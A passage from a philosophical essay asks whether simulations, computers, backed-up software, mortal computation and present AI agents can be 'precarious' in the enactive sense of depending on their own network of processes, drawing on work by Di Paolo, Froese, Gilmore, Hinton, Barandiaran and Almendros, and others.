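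2. Precariousness is not a positive property. A functional description lists what each part contributes, such as keeping molecules inside the cell. Precariousness is the lack of any contribution that would last well enough to sustain the system without its closed organisation.
3. A decay function only approximates this lack, because in a truly autonomous system whatever makes the function hold would itself be precarious. In the model, the programmer supplies the function and the computer keeps applying it.
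4. So models in traditional computational terms, including those made of differential equations, cannot capture full autonomy.

They imply the last sentence of step 3 but don't state it. They also hedge the conclusion, calling it "an open question" whether some modelling technique could capture every aspect of autonomy. They suggest that a full model may have to be a material system whose own processes form a precarious closed network, and say that a computer "does not typically work in this way". "Typically" is needed because the program that refreshes its own memory would work in this way at least in part.

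Enactive writers also object elsewhere to things that a modeller simply supplies. Di Paolo and colleagues raise this objection to the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's mathematical theory of how systems persist. Friston's models include a "Markov blanket", a set of variables that statistically separates a system's inside from its outside. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that it is unclear how the system produces this blanket, which seems to be there "by assumption", and that nothing needs regenerating once the system reaches its steady state. Hirota and colleagues similarly take the definition of precariousness to mean that the processes in a precarious network are not given, because they produce and maintain themselves.

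### Where the argument is weakest

Step 1 is true of rivers, since a simulated river is not wet, but some models do have the property they represent. A simulated adding machine really adds. The question is whether precariousness is more like adding or being wet. Its definition mentions only processes and enabling relations, which suggests that it is more like adding. Di Paolo and Thompson themselves call the concept of autonomy "entirely operational", meaning that an observer can establish by a procedure whether a system is autonomous.

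Step 2 reintroduces matter, because they describe precariousness as an unavoidable aspect of materiality. But simulated processes can lack lasting properties too. For example, nothing about x would keep it at 2 without y. A lack can also be described, just as a map can represent the lack of a bridge by showing a river with no bridge across it.

Step 3 is the weakest. It requires whatever governs the decay to be precarious too, but this requirement has to stop applying at some point, even for a cell. A cell maintains its proteins, but not the physical laws by which molecules diffuse and react. If a fixed rule governing its decay disqualifies the simulated creature, fixed physical laws should disqualify the cell too. A defender of the argument needs to show a relevant difference between a program's rule and a law of physics.

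Membranes decay because of how molecules behave in general, with no physical law specific to membranes, whereas x decays in the two-process model because the modeller wrote in a term for its loss. The same objection applies to much more elaborate models. McShaffrey and colleagues point out that even "whole-cell" models, which join many smaller models of a cell's parts, specify at the start that the cell exists and where its boundaries are.

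This difference justifies step 3 only for models of that kind. A simulation could instead have rules only for particles, with cells forming, persisting and breaking up as a result. It would contain no decay function for a membrane, so the objection in step 3 would not apply. Step 4 therefore claims more than the argument supports, because it covers all traditional computational models.

### A machine that finds its own fuel

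In *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017) aim to show that nothing in the idea of computation prevents a computing system from being autonomous. Their example is a Turing machine, Alan Turing's simple model of a computer. A head moves along a tape and reads one symbol at a time. A fixed table then determines what the head writes, which way it moves and what internal state the machine enters. Turing's machine is an abstraction, but Villalobos and Dewhurst mean a physical one.

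They argue that such a machine is already closed, because what the head writes affects what it later reads. They compare this to a thermostat in a house, but in both cases one process alters another without enabling it. If someone disables the writing, the head can still read. An ordinary Turing machine therefore has feedback but not operational closure in Di Paolo and Thompson's sense.

For their argument about precariousness, Villalobos and Dewhurst imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical energy and computes how to find more of it, so its energy supply and its computations enable each other. Engineers normally make a computer's power supply independent of its computations, so that a wrong answer does not cut off the electricity. Villalobos and Dewhurst regard this independence as a convenience for users, not as part of what a computer is.

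They conclude from this that the machine would have "at least some degree" of precariousness, or something close to it. They take the example to suggest only that a precarious computer is conceivable, and they set aside the norms, purposes and individuality that enactivists connect with precariousness. In the paper's closing summary, however, they make the stronger claim that a simple Turing machine can meet the enactive requirements for autonomy.

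The removal test supports the modest version. Suppose a full tank lasts ten hours and fuel deposits are too rare for the machine to find by luck. If an observer stops the computations that guide the search but leaves the motor running, the machine finds no more fuel and its tank is empty within ten hours. If she blocks the fuel intake instead, the computations stop when the tank is empty. Each process stops without the other, although the surroundings still contain fuel. The machine's activity is therefore closed and precarious. If fuel were so plentiful that the machine kept finding it by luck, the intake would continue without the computations and would not be precarious.

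The machine's parts, by contrast, do not depend on its activity. When the tank is empty, the machine loses power, but the head, wheels and tape stay as they are, and someone could refill the tank a year later and restart it. Running even wears out the wheels and the head, whereas a cell's activity prolongs the life of its parts. The machine improves on Nave's swingball robot by securing its own energy, but it still does not meet Nave's requirement that a system's structures depend on its activity.

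In a separate summary of the paper, Dewhurst imagines a machine that also maintains its own physical structure, and calls it precarious "in just the same sense" as living systems. This could be right, but only if the machine's parts would soon fail without upkeep and the machine also repaired the tools it uses for repairs. A steel machine that polished its casing every day would meet neither condition. Nave's objection would largely not apply to a machine that met both, even though it computed.

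Critics of Villalobos and Dewhurst object that a Turing machine is not adaptive and that its tape is too simple an environment for new forms of autonomy to develop. This objection applies better to the ordinary machine than to the fuel-seeking one, which has to cope with a landscape. It also concerns adaptivity, and a system can be precarious without being adaptive.

A second objection is stronger. Villalobos and Dewhurst use an account of computation that lets the same computation run on many materials, whereas enactivists think that a system's particular body matters. The fuel-seeking machine's computations could also run on a durable computer with mains power, where they would not be precarious. So precariousness belongs to the whole arrangement of tank, motor and computations, not to the computations as such. Villalobos and Dewhurst accept much of this when they write that the material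 machine could be "as robust or as precarious as we want".

Their example is therefore compatible with Di Paolo and Thompson's argument. The machine is a material system whose own processes form a precarious network, which is what Di Paolo and Thompson suggest a full model may have to be. The example doesn't show that a simulated creature can be precarious. If the machine also simulated a bird, the bird would be no more precarious than it would be on a laptop.

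### Simulated metabolism and self-production

The philosopher Margaret Boden separated similar cases in the 1999 article *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, which asks whether a creature in a computer could be alive. Boden distinguished three senses of "metabolism":

- In the weakest sense, it means depending on energy. A simulated creature does this, because the computer that runs it uses electricity.
- In the second sense, the creature has its own store of energy to power what it does, but its body is taken for granted.
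- In the third sense, it also uses energy to build and maintain its body.

Boden argued that life requires metabolism in the third sense, which rules out creatures that exist only in a computer. The fuel-seeking machine has metabolism in the second sense. Many simulated creatures lack even that. They have a number labelled "energy" that falls when they move and rises when they eat, but the computer uses about as much electricity to store a high number as a low one.

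In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) accepts that programs can imitate the circular pattern of self-production. Cellular automata can generate self-producing patterns, and some other programs can rewrite their own rules. Jaeger still thinks it extremely unlikely that a self-producing simulation would count as alive, and the paper argues more broadly that algorithms cannot be agents.

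One of Jaeger's reasons is that an algorithm's instructions and computing environment are fixed in advance from outside. Programs that rewrite their own rules weaken this point. Something must still determine how they apply the new rules, but cells also depend on laws they did not make.

The other reason is that engineers separate software from hardware as completely as they can, so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. Its genes specify the enzymes that read and copy those genes. The enzymes work only after folding into the right shape, and folding depends on chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains.

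The stronger reason is that a simulated creature does not produce the material system that carries out its processes. An enabling arrow runs from the laptop to the creature, but none runs back, because the creature does nothing to keep the laptop running. In a cell, by contrast, arrows run both ways between the genes and the enzymes that read them.

But the creature's processes could still be precarious even if the dependence runs only one way. Their precariousness turns on whether the laptop would keep x going without y. It would not, because it carries out the decline of x as reliably as it carried out the production. Jaeger's argument counts against material self-production in simulations, but it leaves open whether simulated processes depend on one another in the way the definition requires.

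### Precariousness relative to a level

For a pattern in a simulation, Beer and Di Paolo's distinction between what is built in and what emerges depends on the level of description. Someone studying the Game of Life treats the rule as built in and the glider as emergent. To an engineer, even the rule depends on upkeep, because a processor applies it and the processor may overheat.

This suggests defining precariousness relative to a level. A network is precarious at a given level if each of its processes would stop without the network while the rules and materials of that level kept working as usual. This definition extends Beer and Di Paolo's criterion and does not come from the enactive literature. It makes x and y precarious at the level of the simulation, and a cell precarious at the level of chemistry.

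The relative notion states a fact about how a computer behaves when it runs the simulation. An observer can interfere with the simulated processes and see what stops, and the result may surprise the programmer. A starving character in a novel has no processes that a reader could test in this way.

But this notion creates a problem for enactivists, because precariousness would no longer rule out one of the trivial cases it was meant to exclude. Di Paolo excluded the ring of black cells because its update rules are not precarious. If the rules count as the laws of that level, this reason no longer applies, and the ring is precarious at its own level.

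In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands (2025) describe patterns in the Game of Life as autonomous but not living. They use an older sense of autonomy, based on closure and self-reference, so they are not claiming that the patterns are precarious. They also warn against confusing a thing with its description. An algorithm can describe a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine, but the governor does not run an algorithm. By the same reasoning, a program that describes decay need not itself be decaying.

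*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* applies Di Paolo's idea directly to a simulated pattern. It studies growing neural cellular automata, in which every square of a grid runs the same small neural network and the squares together grow a shape and repair it. The squares of the finished shape keep changing in a recurring way. When the experimenters suppressed small updates linked to these changes, the shape recovered less well from damage. The paper calls this "an empirical analogue of precariousness". The word "analogue" is appropriate because poorer recovery is a contextual effect. To pass the removal test, suppressing the updates would have to stop the processes that make up the shape.

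Even if a pattern such as a glider counts as precarious on the grid, its representation in the computer's memory does not seem to. On the grid, an on-square with no on-neighbours turns off at the next tick. In memory, the charges that represent the square would stay as they are until the program overwrote them. So the tendency to stop that Di Paolo and Thompson describe exists on the grid but not in the memory. The charges do tend to leak, but the refresh circuit counteracts this without any contribution from the glider.

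The glider thus counteracts a decline that the program produces, while the refresh circuit counteracts the physical decay of the memory. This is the clearest reason to deny that a simulated creature is physically precarious, and it applies however detailed the simulation is, as long as the memory's upkeep does not depend on the creature.

Relative precariousness is enough for some purposes. McShaffrey and colleagues, for example, can use simulations to study how a cell's limits arise without deciding whether anything in the computer is materially precarious.

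An enactivist who wants precariousness to explain why things matter to an organism also has to explain why physical decline can give a system something to lose when programmed decline cannot. Di Paolo and Thompson identify this difference when they appeal to materiality, but they do not explain why it should matter. The fact that anyone with access to the program can pause a simulated decline does not separate simulations from living things, because a biologist can also freeze some cells and thaw them alive.

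## Whether a system that can be restored from backup can be precarious

Biologists can freeze and revive only some cells, but engineers can stop and restart almost any program. If a program crashes, they can restart it from a snapshot, a stored copy of its complete state. *Mortal Machines* (2025), a short workshop paper, is about what mortality means for processes that people can copy, pause, reset or erase. The same operations raise a narrower question about whether software can be precarious, because a process that can start again after its network has gone may seem never to have depended on that network.

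### Pausing, restoring and copying

When an operating system pauses a program, the processor stops carrying out instructions from that program, but the program's data stay in memory. A processor running several programs switches between them many times a second, so a program can spend most of its time paused without its user noticing.

Restoring a program is different, because the earlier run has ended and its data are no longer in memory. Only a file describing an earlier state remains.

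| Operation | What stops | What persists | What does the restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The carrying out of instructions | The complete current state, in memory | The operating system |
| Restoring on the same machine | The run; its work since the snapshot is lost | An earlier state, in storage, and the machine | An operator or a recovery program |
| Restoring on another machine | The run, and perhaps the first machine | An earlier state, stored elsewhere | An operator or a recovery program, using a second machine |
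| Running several copies | Nothing, until a copy fails | The other copies, which drift apart as they receive different inputs | Nothing, because the others are already running |

A snapshot can undo a decline from which a network could not recover. Suppose an observer simulates the two-process model, with both levels at 2 and d at 1 per hour, and cuts the links between the processes. She saves a snapshot after one hour, when both levels are at 0.74. After two hours they are at 0.27, well below the tipping point of 0.5, so reconnecting the processes would no longer help. But if she first loads the snapshot, which replaces the levels from outside the network, and then reconnects the processes, both levels climb back to 2.

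### Whether a backup counts as external support

There are at least three ways to apply the definition of precariousness to a system that can be restored from backup. All three are inferences from the definition, not reported positions.

A backup does not remove precariousness in the way that external support does. Di Paolo and Thompson do not count a process as precarious if external support would keep it going without the network, as the gas burner did for the two logs. A backup also comes from outside the network, but a stored file keeps nothing going. After a crash, the program's processes stay stopped until something loads the file, which could take a second or a year.

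This view is more convincing when a second copy is already running. Some online services keep a standby copy that receives the same inputs and takes over if the main copy fails. If the observer has listed "the answering of customers' requests" as the process, it continues after the failure and so is not precarious, whereas "this copy's calculations" would stop. But the support here comes from another running process, not from a stored state.

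One could argue instead that a backup makes no difference. Under the definition, a process is precarious if it would stop without its network, and restarting it later does not change that. This reading fits the wording best, but it does not make software precarious. Most programs do nothing to maintain the memory they run in, whether or not they are backed up. Some also have no tendency to stop, so deleting their backups would not make them precarious. *Artificial Death*, for example, observes that a program that keeps copying itself is essentially an endless loop, which would not end on its own.

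### What a daily snapshot saves

The remaining possibility is that a backup lowers the degree of precariousness, because it reduces what a failure can destroy. Suppose a program saves a snapshot every 24 hours and fails at random times, once every 100 days on average. A failure is equally likely at any point between snapshots, so it destroys 12 hours of work on average, or 0.5% of the work done in 100 days. With hourly snapshots, it would destroy half an hour of work on average, or about 0.02%. With no snapshots, it would destroy all the work done since the program last started, which is 100 days' work on average.

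These differences are large, but they improve only one of the five measures of precariousness set out earlier, ease of repair. A power cut stops the program just as quickly whether the last snapshot is a minute old or a month old. The number of hours lost measures the harm done by a failure, and a process can depend entirely on its network even if losing it does little harm.

The loss also depends on what the program was doing. If it was working through stored data, it can repeat the lost 12 hours and reach the same state, but conversations with people can't be rerun exactly. More frequent snapshots reduce the loss in both cases, but even one taken just before the crash is a file that does nothing until something runs it.

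### Living things that stop and start

Some animals can stop and restart. If the ability to restart removed precariousness, these animals would not be precarious even while they were active. Their ability to restart also conflicts with a claim by the philosopher Daniel Nicholson, reported by McGilchrist, that organisms, unlike machines, have no off switch, and that an organism would die if its flow of matter and energy stopped for an instant. The biologist J.B.S. Haldane similarly compared an animal to a flame, which nobody can stop, take apart for inspection and start again.

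Several organisms seem to be exceptions. Bacterial spores can lie dormant until nutrients return. Tardigrades, tiny eight-legged animals, can dry out and become active again when water returns. Clinics freeze human embryos and later thaw and implant them. Researchers have revived nematodes, a kind of small worm, that had been frozen in Siberian permafrost for about 46,000 years.

Gilmore's *What it is to die* discusses whether metabolism really stops in organisms such as dried nematodes. The biologist David Keilin coined the word "cryptobiosis" for a state in which metabolism becomes hardly measurable or comes reversibly to a standstill. In one sensitive test, researchers feed an organism radioactively labelled glucose and look for labelled carbon dioxide. The test can detect metabolism at 0.01% of the normal rate, and it detects none in dried nematodes. This doesn't prove that their metabolism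 is exactly zero, but if it is, an organism's metabolism can stop without the organism dying.

A tardigrade can dry out and later restart, but its processes are still precarious while it is active. If one of its cells breaks open, the reactions inside fail for the same reasons as in any other animal. So the ability to pause does not remove precariousness in animals, and there is no obvious reason why it should in programs.

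A dried tardigrade is harder to classify. If no process is running in it, there is nothing for the removal test to stop. For the moment, its membranes and proteins last without metabolism. Philosophers and biologists have variously called dormant organisms alive, dead or neither. Gilmore defends the last view because being alive requires active vital processes, whereas dying means losing the capacity for them. By analogy, a dried tardigrade has no precarious processes at present but can resume them, though *What it is to die* does not discuss precariousness.

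Gilmore also shows why pausing differs from restoring, using the example of a frozen bacterium that would return to normal if thawed. While it is frozen, its chromosome and many of its proteins break up, so that it would now decompose if thawed. Sufficiently advanced technology might still repair it, but Gilmore thinks it has died, because it has lost its own capacity to restart. A paused program resembles the intact bacterium, because its whole state is still in place. If the program is no longer in memory, it resembles the damaged bacterium, even if a snapshot exists, because something else has to supply its state.

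### A body scan on file

Dormancy is therefore a better analogy for pausing a system than for restoring it from backup. A closer parallel to a backup is a perfect scan of a person's body, stored in a distant archive, from which a future machine could build a duplicate. If a backup counts as external support, her cells are not precarious while the scan exists. They would become precarious the moment a fire destroyed the archive, even though nothing in or near her body had changed.

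An argument by Gilmore seems to rule this out. Gilmore imagines two people who fall into icy lakes, one in 1920 and one in 2020, and whose vital processes stop. Their bodies are identical, atom for atom, but only technology invented after the 1970s could revive either of them. Gilmore concludes that whether each of them has died cannot depend on the available technology. Whether an organism can resume its vital processes depends only on what is happening inside it.

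This principle does not carry over directly, because precariousness depends on surroundings. A well-stocked laboratory vessel can affect whether a reaction is precarious because it supplies the reaction with material while the cell is missing. But the archive supplies nothing to the person's cells, so it cannot be an enabling condition for them, and destroying it does not change whether they are precarious.

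Connecting the archive to a machine that builds a duplicate as soon as she dies would not change this. Her membranes would still fall apart, and new ones would form somewhere else. An observer could call this one continuing process only by describing it very loosely, for example as "there is a body of this design somewhere". We routinely describe software this way. We say a program is still running after it moves to another machine, because we usually care about what it does, not which circuits do it. This may be why a backup seems to protect a program's processes when a body scan clearly doesn't protect a person's cells.

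### Whether irreplaceability is part of precariousness

Froese's *Life is Precious Because it is Precarious* (2017) makes the strongest published case for treating restorable systems differently. Froese argues that life matters to an organism because the organism must constantly create the conditions of its own existence, which is "unique and irreplaceable".

Part of the argument is a reply to Gershenson's (2009) essay *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?*, which treats death as a loss of organisation. Putting an animal in a blender keeps its molecules but destroys their organisation. In a passage that Froese quotes, Gershenson says that a living system has died even if we can create another with the same organisation, because that particular instance of the organisation is lost.

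Froese accepts this answer for organisms but not for simulated agents. On Froese's view, a simulated agent is nothing more than its organisation. If someone runs the same agent again later, nothing at the level of the computation distinguishes it from the earlier one, so its absence was only temporary. A living organism, by contrast, is always more than any description of its organisation, and no copy could be that organism. Froese concludes that precarious existence requires both the potential to disintegrate and that the loss be irrevocable.

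Froese makes irreplaceability part of precariousness, whereas Di Paolo and Thompson's definition requires only that a process would stop or run down. Treating irreplaceability as an added condition is clearer, because either property can occur without the other. A painting may be irreplaceable without being kept in existence by a network of processes. Two bacteria produced by the same division may be almost exactly alike, but each still depends on its own metabolism, which the other's existence does not sustain.

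A footnote in the Spanish version, *La vida es preciosa por ser precaria*, also suggests this. Some single-celled organisms do not age and can live as long as conditions stay favourable. Froese still counts them as mortal in the relevant sense, because they live by actively avoiding disintegration and will die if conditions become bad enough. The same reasoning would apply to an organism with a perfect duplicate.

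Froese also compares organisms and simulated agents unevenly, treating the organism as a particular living body but the agent as an abstract pattern. An abstract pattern can't stop, whether or not anyone has saved it. But a particular run of the program ends permanently when it stops, because restoring the program starts a new run. Froese could reply that the run belongs to the computer and not to the agent. In that case, the agent's abstractness would be the reason it isn't precarious, whether or not it had a backup.

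Irreplaceability may matter more for explaining why an individual cares about continuing. Someone who expected to wake up from last night's backup might fear an accident less, even though their cells were as precarious as before. Whether that would be reasonable depends on whether the restored person would be the same person. Stendera reports an argument by the philosopher Massimiliano Cappuccio that, if embodied theories of mind are right, they would not be. On these theories, a mind consists partly of loops of interaction between a particular body and its surroundings. Cappuccio allows that minds could exist in different materials but denies that a mind could be moved from one material to another and remain the same mind.

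If Cappuccio is right, embodied minds are irreplaceable because of how they work, and a stored copy does not reduce what the original loses by dying. This argument does not make ordinary software irreplaceable, since engineers try to make a program behave the same way on any suitable machine.

### Death and suspension for a formal agent

An agent can be at risk of ending without having a body or a metabolism at all. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death for an idealised agent that interacts with its environment in steps. At each step the agent acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent dies if the next percept never comes. Writing h for the history so far, a for the agent's action and ν(e | h, a) for the probability of percept e, they define the probability of death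 at that step as:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

The sum covers every possible percept. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, for example, the agent has a 3% chance of dying.

Martin and colleagues also consider a definition under which the agent dies by entering a state it can never leave, where it receives the same percept forever. They prove that every policy has the same expected reward under both definitions, provided that the reward in the permanent state is 0. An agent that maximises expected reward will therefore behave the same way under both.

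Each step in this model is one interaction, however long it takes. If an operator pauses the agent for a year after step 10, the percept for step 11 still arrives, so the agent was suspended but did not die. Restoring an agent from a snapshot is harder to describe in the model. Suppose the agent fails at step 100 and an operator restores it to its state at step 90. The model has no operation that removes ten steps from a history. We could say that one run died at step 100 and another began with the same first 90 steps, but this goes beyond what Martin and colleagues define.

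Whether an agent avoids or seeks death can depend on an arbitrary choice of where to set zero on its reward scale. Suppose an agent knows how its environment works and can expect an average reward of 0.3 per step if it survives. Death is worth 0 to it, so it avoids dying. If a designer subtracts 1 from every reward, survival is worth −0.7 per step while death is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death. None of its processes has become more or less dependent on the others. An agent's efforts to survive are therefore poor evidence that it is precarious.

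They also show that in an environment where AIXI, an idealised agent that has to learn about its environment, might die, its estimate of that risk tends towards zero as it survives, whatever the true risk. This happens because AIXI only learns from steps it has survived. Similarly, a program restored from a snapshot taken before it failed has no trace of the failure unless someone adds a record of it.

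### Who keeps the archive going

Storage wears out too, so backing up a program might seem to move its precariousness to a larger network of hardware and people. Suppose each storage drive has a 2% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. A single copy that nobody looks after has about a 36% chance of surviving 50 years. With copies on three drives, the chance of losing all three is still about 26%. Upkeep does far more to preserve the data than the extra copies do. If someone replaces each failed drive within a week and copies the data across, the chance of losing everything over 50 years falls to less than one in a million.

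This shows that archives need upkeep, but not that the program belongs to a precarious network. For that, the work of maintaining the drives must also depend on the program. In a large data centre, it usually doesn't depend on it significantly. If one customer's program stops, the staff go on replacing drives for everyone else, so their work is external support.

In a small firm whose only income comes from one program, the program earns money from customers, the money pays the staff, and the staff maintain the servers that run the program. If any of these activities stopped for good, the others would soon stop too, so together they plausibly form a closed and precarious network. A backup helps this network survive a crash, because the staff can restore the program before the money runs out, but the activities still depend on each other.

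The firm's precariousness does not extend to everything in the program. If the program simulates a bird, the bird's processes need a separate test, because a precarious support does not necessarily make what it supports precarious. For example, a ventilator may depend on a failing electricity grid, but this does not make the patient's breathing depend on their brainstem.

### Mortal computation

Backups work because engineers keep software separate from hardware. In a 2022 paper on a learning algorithm, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving up this separation. He described a system that learns to use the quirks of one device, such as connections that differ widely and in unknown ways from those in other devices. The parameter values it learns would be useless on any other device, so the computation "dies with the hardware", and Hinton called this mortal computation. Ordinary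 software is immortal in this sense because people can copy what it has learned to another machine.

One practical reason to accept the loss is to save power. Ororbia and Friston point out in *Mortal Computation* (2023) that moving data between a computer's processor and its separate memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic done on those data. A device that calculates within its own memory avoids much of that power use.

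*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) formally defines mortal and immortal computation. A computation is immortal if it consists entirely of combinations of operations from some reference set, such as the instructions built into a type of processor. Any system that can carry out the computation must then be able to carry out those operations. A computation is mortal if there is no such set.

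Kleiner finds two ways to read Hinton's proposal. In the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that an outside programmer doesn't fully know. Someone who measured the device closely enough could copy it, so its mortality would depend on what engineers can find out, much as the person's replaceability depended on a distant archive. In the second, a mortal computation goes beyond what standard models of computation allow, and no ordinary program could reproduce it exactly.

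Mortal computation would make a system irreplaceable, at least in practice, which would partly meet Froese's extra condition. It would not by itself make the system precarious. Suppose a chip stores what it has learned in components that keep their settings when the power is off. Nobody can transfer those settings to another chip, and they are lost if the chip breaks. But they last for years whether or not the chip calculates anything, so they do not depend on its activity.

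Ororbia and Friston ask for more than Hinton does. Their informal definition of a mortal computer has five conditions:

- It has a boundary and an internal structure that models its relation to its surroundings.
- It has basic requirements for its own persistence, such as not overheating, and these lead it to seek resources.
- It regulates itself to keep essential quantities within suitable ranges.
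- It infers, learns and selects its own structure, and all three processes minimise free energy, the quantity at the centre of Friston's theory.
- Its designers develop its hardware and software together, so that the hardware can physically carry out these processes.

Ororbia and Friston divide mortal computers into three classes. Homeostatic ones meet the five conditions, allostatic ones also regulate themselves more flexibly and according to context, and autopoietic ones add self-repair and self-replication. Only the last class comes close to what enactivists mean by a living system. The main example of the homeostatic class is the homeostat, an electromechanical device built by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. When a disturbance pushed its controlled quantities out of range, it switched between settings until it found one that brought them back. Its switches and wires would have lasted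 without this activity.

Another device on their list comes much closer to being precarious. In the 1950s the cyberneticist Gordon Pask passed a current between electrodes in a dish of acidic metal solution. Threads of iron grew between the electrodes and carried current because they conducted better than the solution. A thread that carried no current dissolved back into the acid.

By the removal test, a thread and the strong current along it are precarious. The thread dissolves without the current, and the strong current along that path stops without the thread, although a weaker one may still pass through the solution. The power supply and the acid are external support. This pair differs from Nave's robot and ball because the thread is a structure that falls apart without the activity it makes possible. The thread would also be hard to copy, since it grew in one dish under one history of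 currents, but having an exact plan for growing another would not make it less precarious, because it would still dissolve without the current.

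## How present AI agents fare on the test

Pask's iron thread dissolved when its current stopped, but a language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay in storage whether or not anyone uses the model. A present AI agent's structure is therefore unlikely to depend on what the agent does. Its activity might still pass the removal test, as the activity of Nave's robot and ball does. The verdicts below on a chatbot, an agent with lasting memory, a robot that recharges itself and a simulated agent that can die are inferences from the definition, not published findings.

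### A chatbot

A chatbot built on a language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the program picks one that marks the end. Barandiaran and Almendros, in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024), point out that only the text carries over from one step to the next. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes.

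Suppose an observer lists two processes, computing tokens and the growth of the text. The text stops growing if the computing stops. But if she throws away each new token instead of adding it, the computing continues on the same text. The computing therefore does not depend on the text's growth, and the two processes do not form a closed network. Electricity, servers and the software that passes messages along keep the computing going, and none of these depends on the text it produces. Barandiaran and Almendros add that the hardware does not depend on what it processes, or even on whether it processes anything.

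A chatbot and its user together form a loop. Each message from the user enables a reply, and the replies enable further messages, since few people keep writing to a chatbot that has stopped answering. A conversation can therefore be closed and precarious, as De Jaegher and Di Paolo say of encounters between people. But only the conversation is precarious, because the model goes on answering other users after the conversation ends.

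Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, deny that a language model takes part in conversation as a person does. In their view, people who say that these models have mastered language wrongly assume that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. Enactivists think of language as something people do, and Birhane and McGann identify three features of it that language models lack:

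- Embodiment: speaking is the activity of a body with its own history.
- Participation: speakers regulate one another and the activity they share.
- Precariousness: the speaker and the interaction can fail, so something is at stake.

On the third, they argue that a language model has no processes of self-production that could be at risk. This requirement is stricter than the removal test, which a conversation can pass even though neither side produces the other, but the model itself fails both.

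Barandiaran and Almendros reach a similar verdict by asking whether ChatGPT is an agent. They say an agent must sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, its norms must come from its own conditions of survival, and it must be the main source of what it does. They argue that ChatGPT fails all three conditions, because people maintain it, designers choose the error measure used to train it, and it responds only when prompted. On norms, they add that an agent risks degrading unless it acts, whereas ChatGPT operates "without such precariousness". *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise holds that a language model has no standards of success of its own and needs an outside signal to determine whether an answer is good.

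Barandiaran and Almendros call language models "language automata". An automaton can carry out long sequences of operations without supervision but does not define its own identity or norms. They describe ChatGPT as a library that talks, because it makes a vast body of human writing available in conversation. They do not rule out that other digital systems could become agents.

The most direct challenge to these arguments comes from within enactivism. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered* (2026), Froese observes that enactive theories had long considered the linguistic competence of language models impossible without the perspective of a living being. Froese argues that either these models make sense of the world without a biological body, or such competence does not require sense-making. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that Froese favours the first option and attributes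 a technological form of embodiment to the models. But neither option makes a chatbot precarious. The first changes what sense-making requires, and under the second, fluent speech is no longer a reason to expect precariousness.

### An agent with lasting memory

Engineers have since given many language models stored memories, tools and timers that start them without a prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions make a model more the source of its own actions, but they say it still doesn't sustain itself or have its own norms. In *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that the underlying model still has no memory. What persists depends on how the surrounding software or the user stores, shortens and reinserts earlier text.

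*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents designed around their own persistence, which ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. A timer wakes each agent, which reads files it has written about its identity and how to act. Background processes then revise its memory and suggest changes to the files. Each call to the language model uses part of the agent's budget, and an agent that exhausts its budget counts as dead. Masumori and colleagues do not claim to have created artificial life.

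An observer could list three processes: waking the agent, updating its memory files and paying for its calls. If the updates stop, the timer still wakes the agent, which then acts on old files. If the agent stops waking, the files stay on the disk. Updating the memory therefore affects what the agent does when it wakes but does not enable it to wake.

The payments do not close a loop either, as long as people supply the budget. One agent's activity at first even worked against its own support, because the agent woke every five minutes, dozens of times a night, and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers then lengthened the interval between wakings.

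The verdict could change if an agent earned the money for its own calls and nobody else added to its budget. The earning and the calls would then each stop without the other, as in the fuel-seeking machine. The project reported a first outside income, but it also used a fixed monthly budget, and people opened accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. This help is external support, except for any that would stop if the agents failed to earn.

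### A robot that recharges itself

A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charging dock passes more easily, for the same reason as the fuel-seeking machine. Its steering and charging each stop without the other, unless the owner carries the robot to the dock whenever it gets stuck. The house's electricity counts as external support.

Charging also preserves the robot's battery. An empty lithium-ion battery keeps losing charge slowly, and after some months it may no longer recharge. So the robot partly meets Nave's requirement that a system's structures depend on its activity. But its wheels, motor and circuits last without charging, and repeated charging wears out the battery.

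### A simulated agent that can die

In an August 2026 paper, Chen and Chen turn Birhane and McGann's three features into conditions that an engineer can check. On their working definition, an artifact has synthetic precariousness if it regulates the conditions of its own continued organisation, integrity or capacity. Those conditions must be able to deteriorate or fail, the artifact's actions must partly determine how they change, and the changes must affect its later actions.

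They use the three conditions to classify families of artifacts. "No" in the table includes cases that meet a condition only in part.

| Artifact family | Embodiment | Linguistic participation | Precariousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots without memory | No | No | No |
| Personal agents with lasting memory | No | Yes | No |
| Recommenders that learn from clicks | No | Yes | No |
| Strategic language agents without bodies | No | Yes | No |
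| Robots that carry out tasks | Yes | No | No |
| Conversational agents with bodies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agents that regulate internal needs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Models of self-producing systems | Yes | No | Yes |
| Six published systems, and Chen and Chen's own agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The boundary cases show what Chen and Chen mean by partial precariousness. One robot has variables for hunger, thirst and curiosity that shape how it learns words, but it keeps operating even when these variables run out. In a version of the game *Among Us*, agents can be permanently eliminated, but Chen and Chen treat this as one event in a game the team is trying to win.

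They apply this standard unevenly. In one of the six qualifying systems, an agent that loses its health can do nothing until another agent revives it, so the loss need not be permanent. In another, *DECIDE-SIM*, an agent whose power reaches zero shuts down for good.

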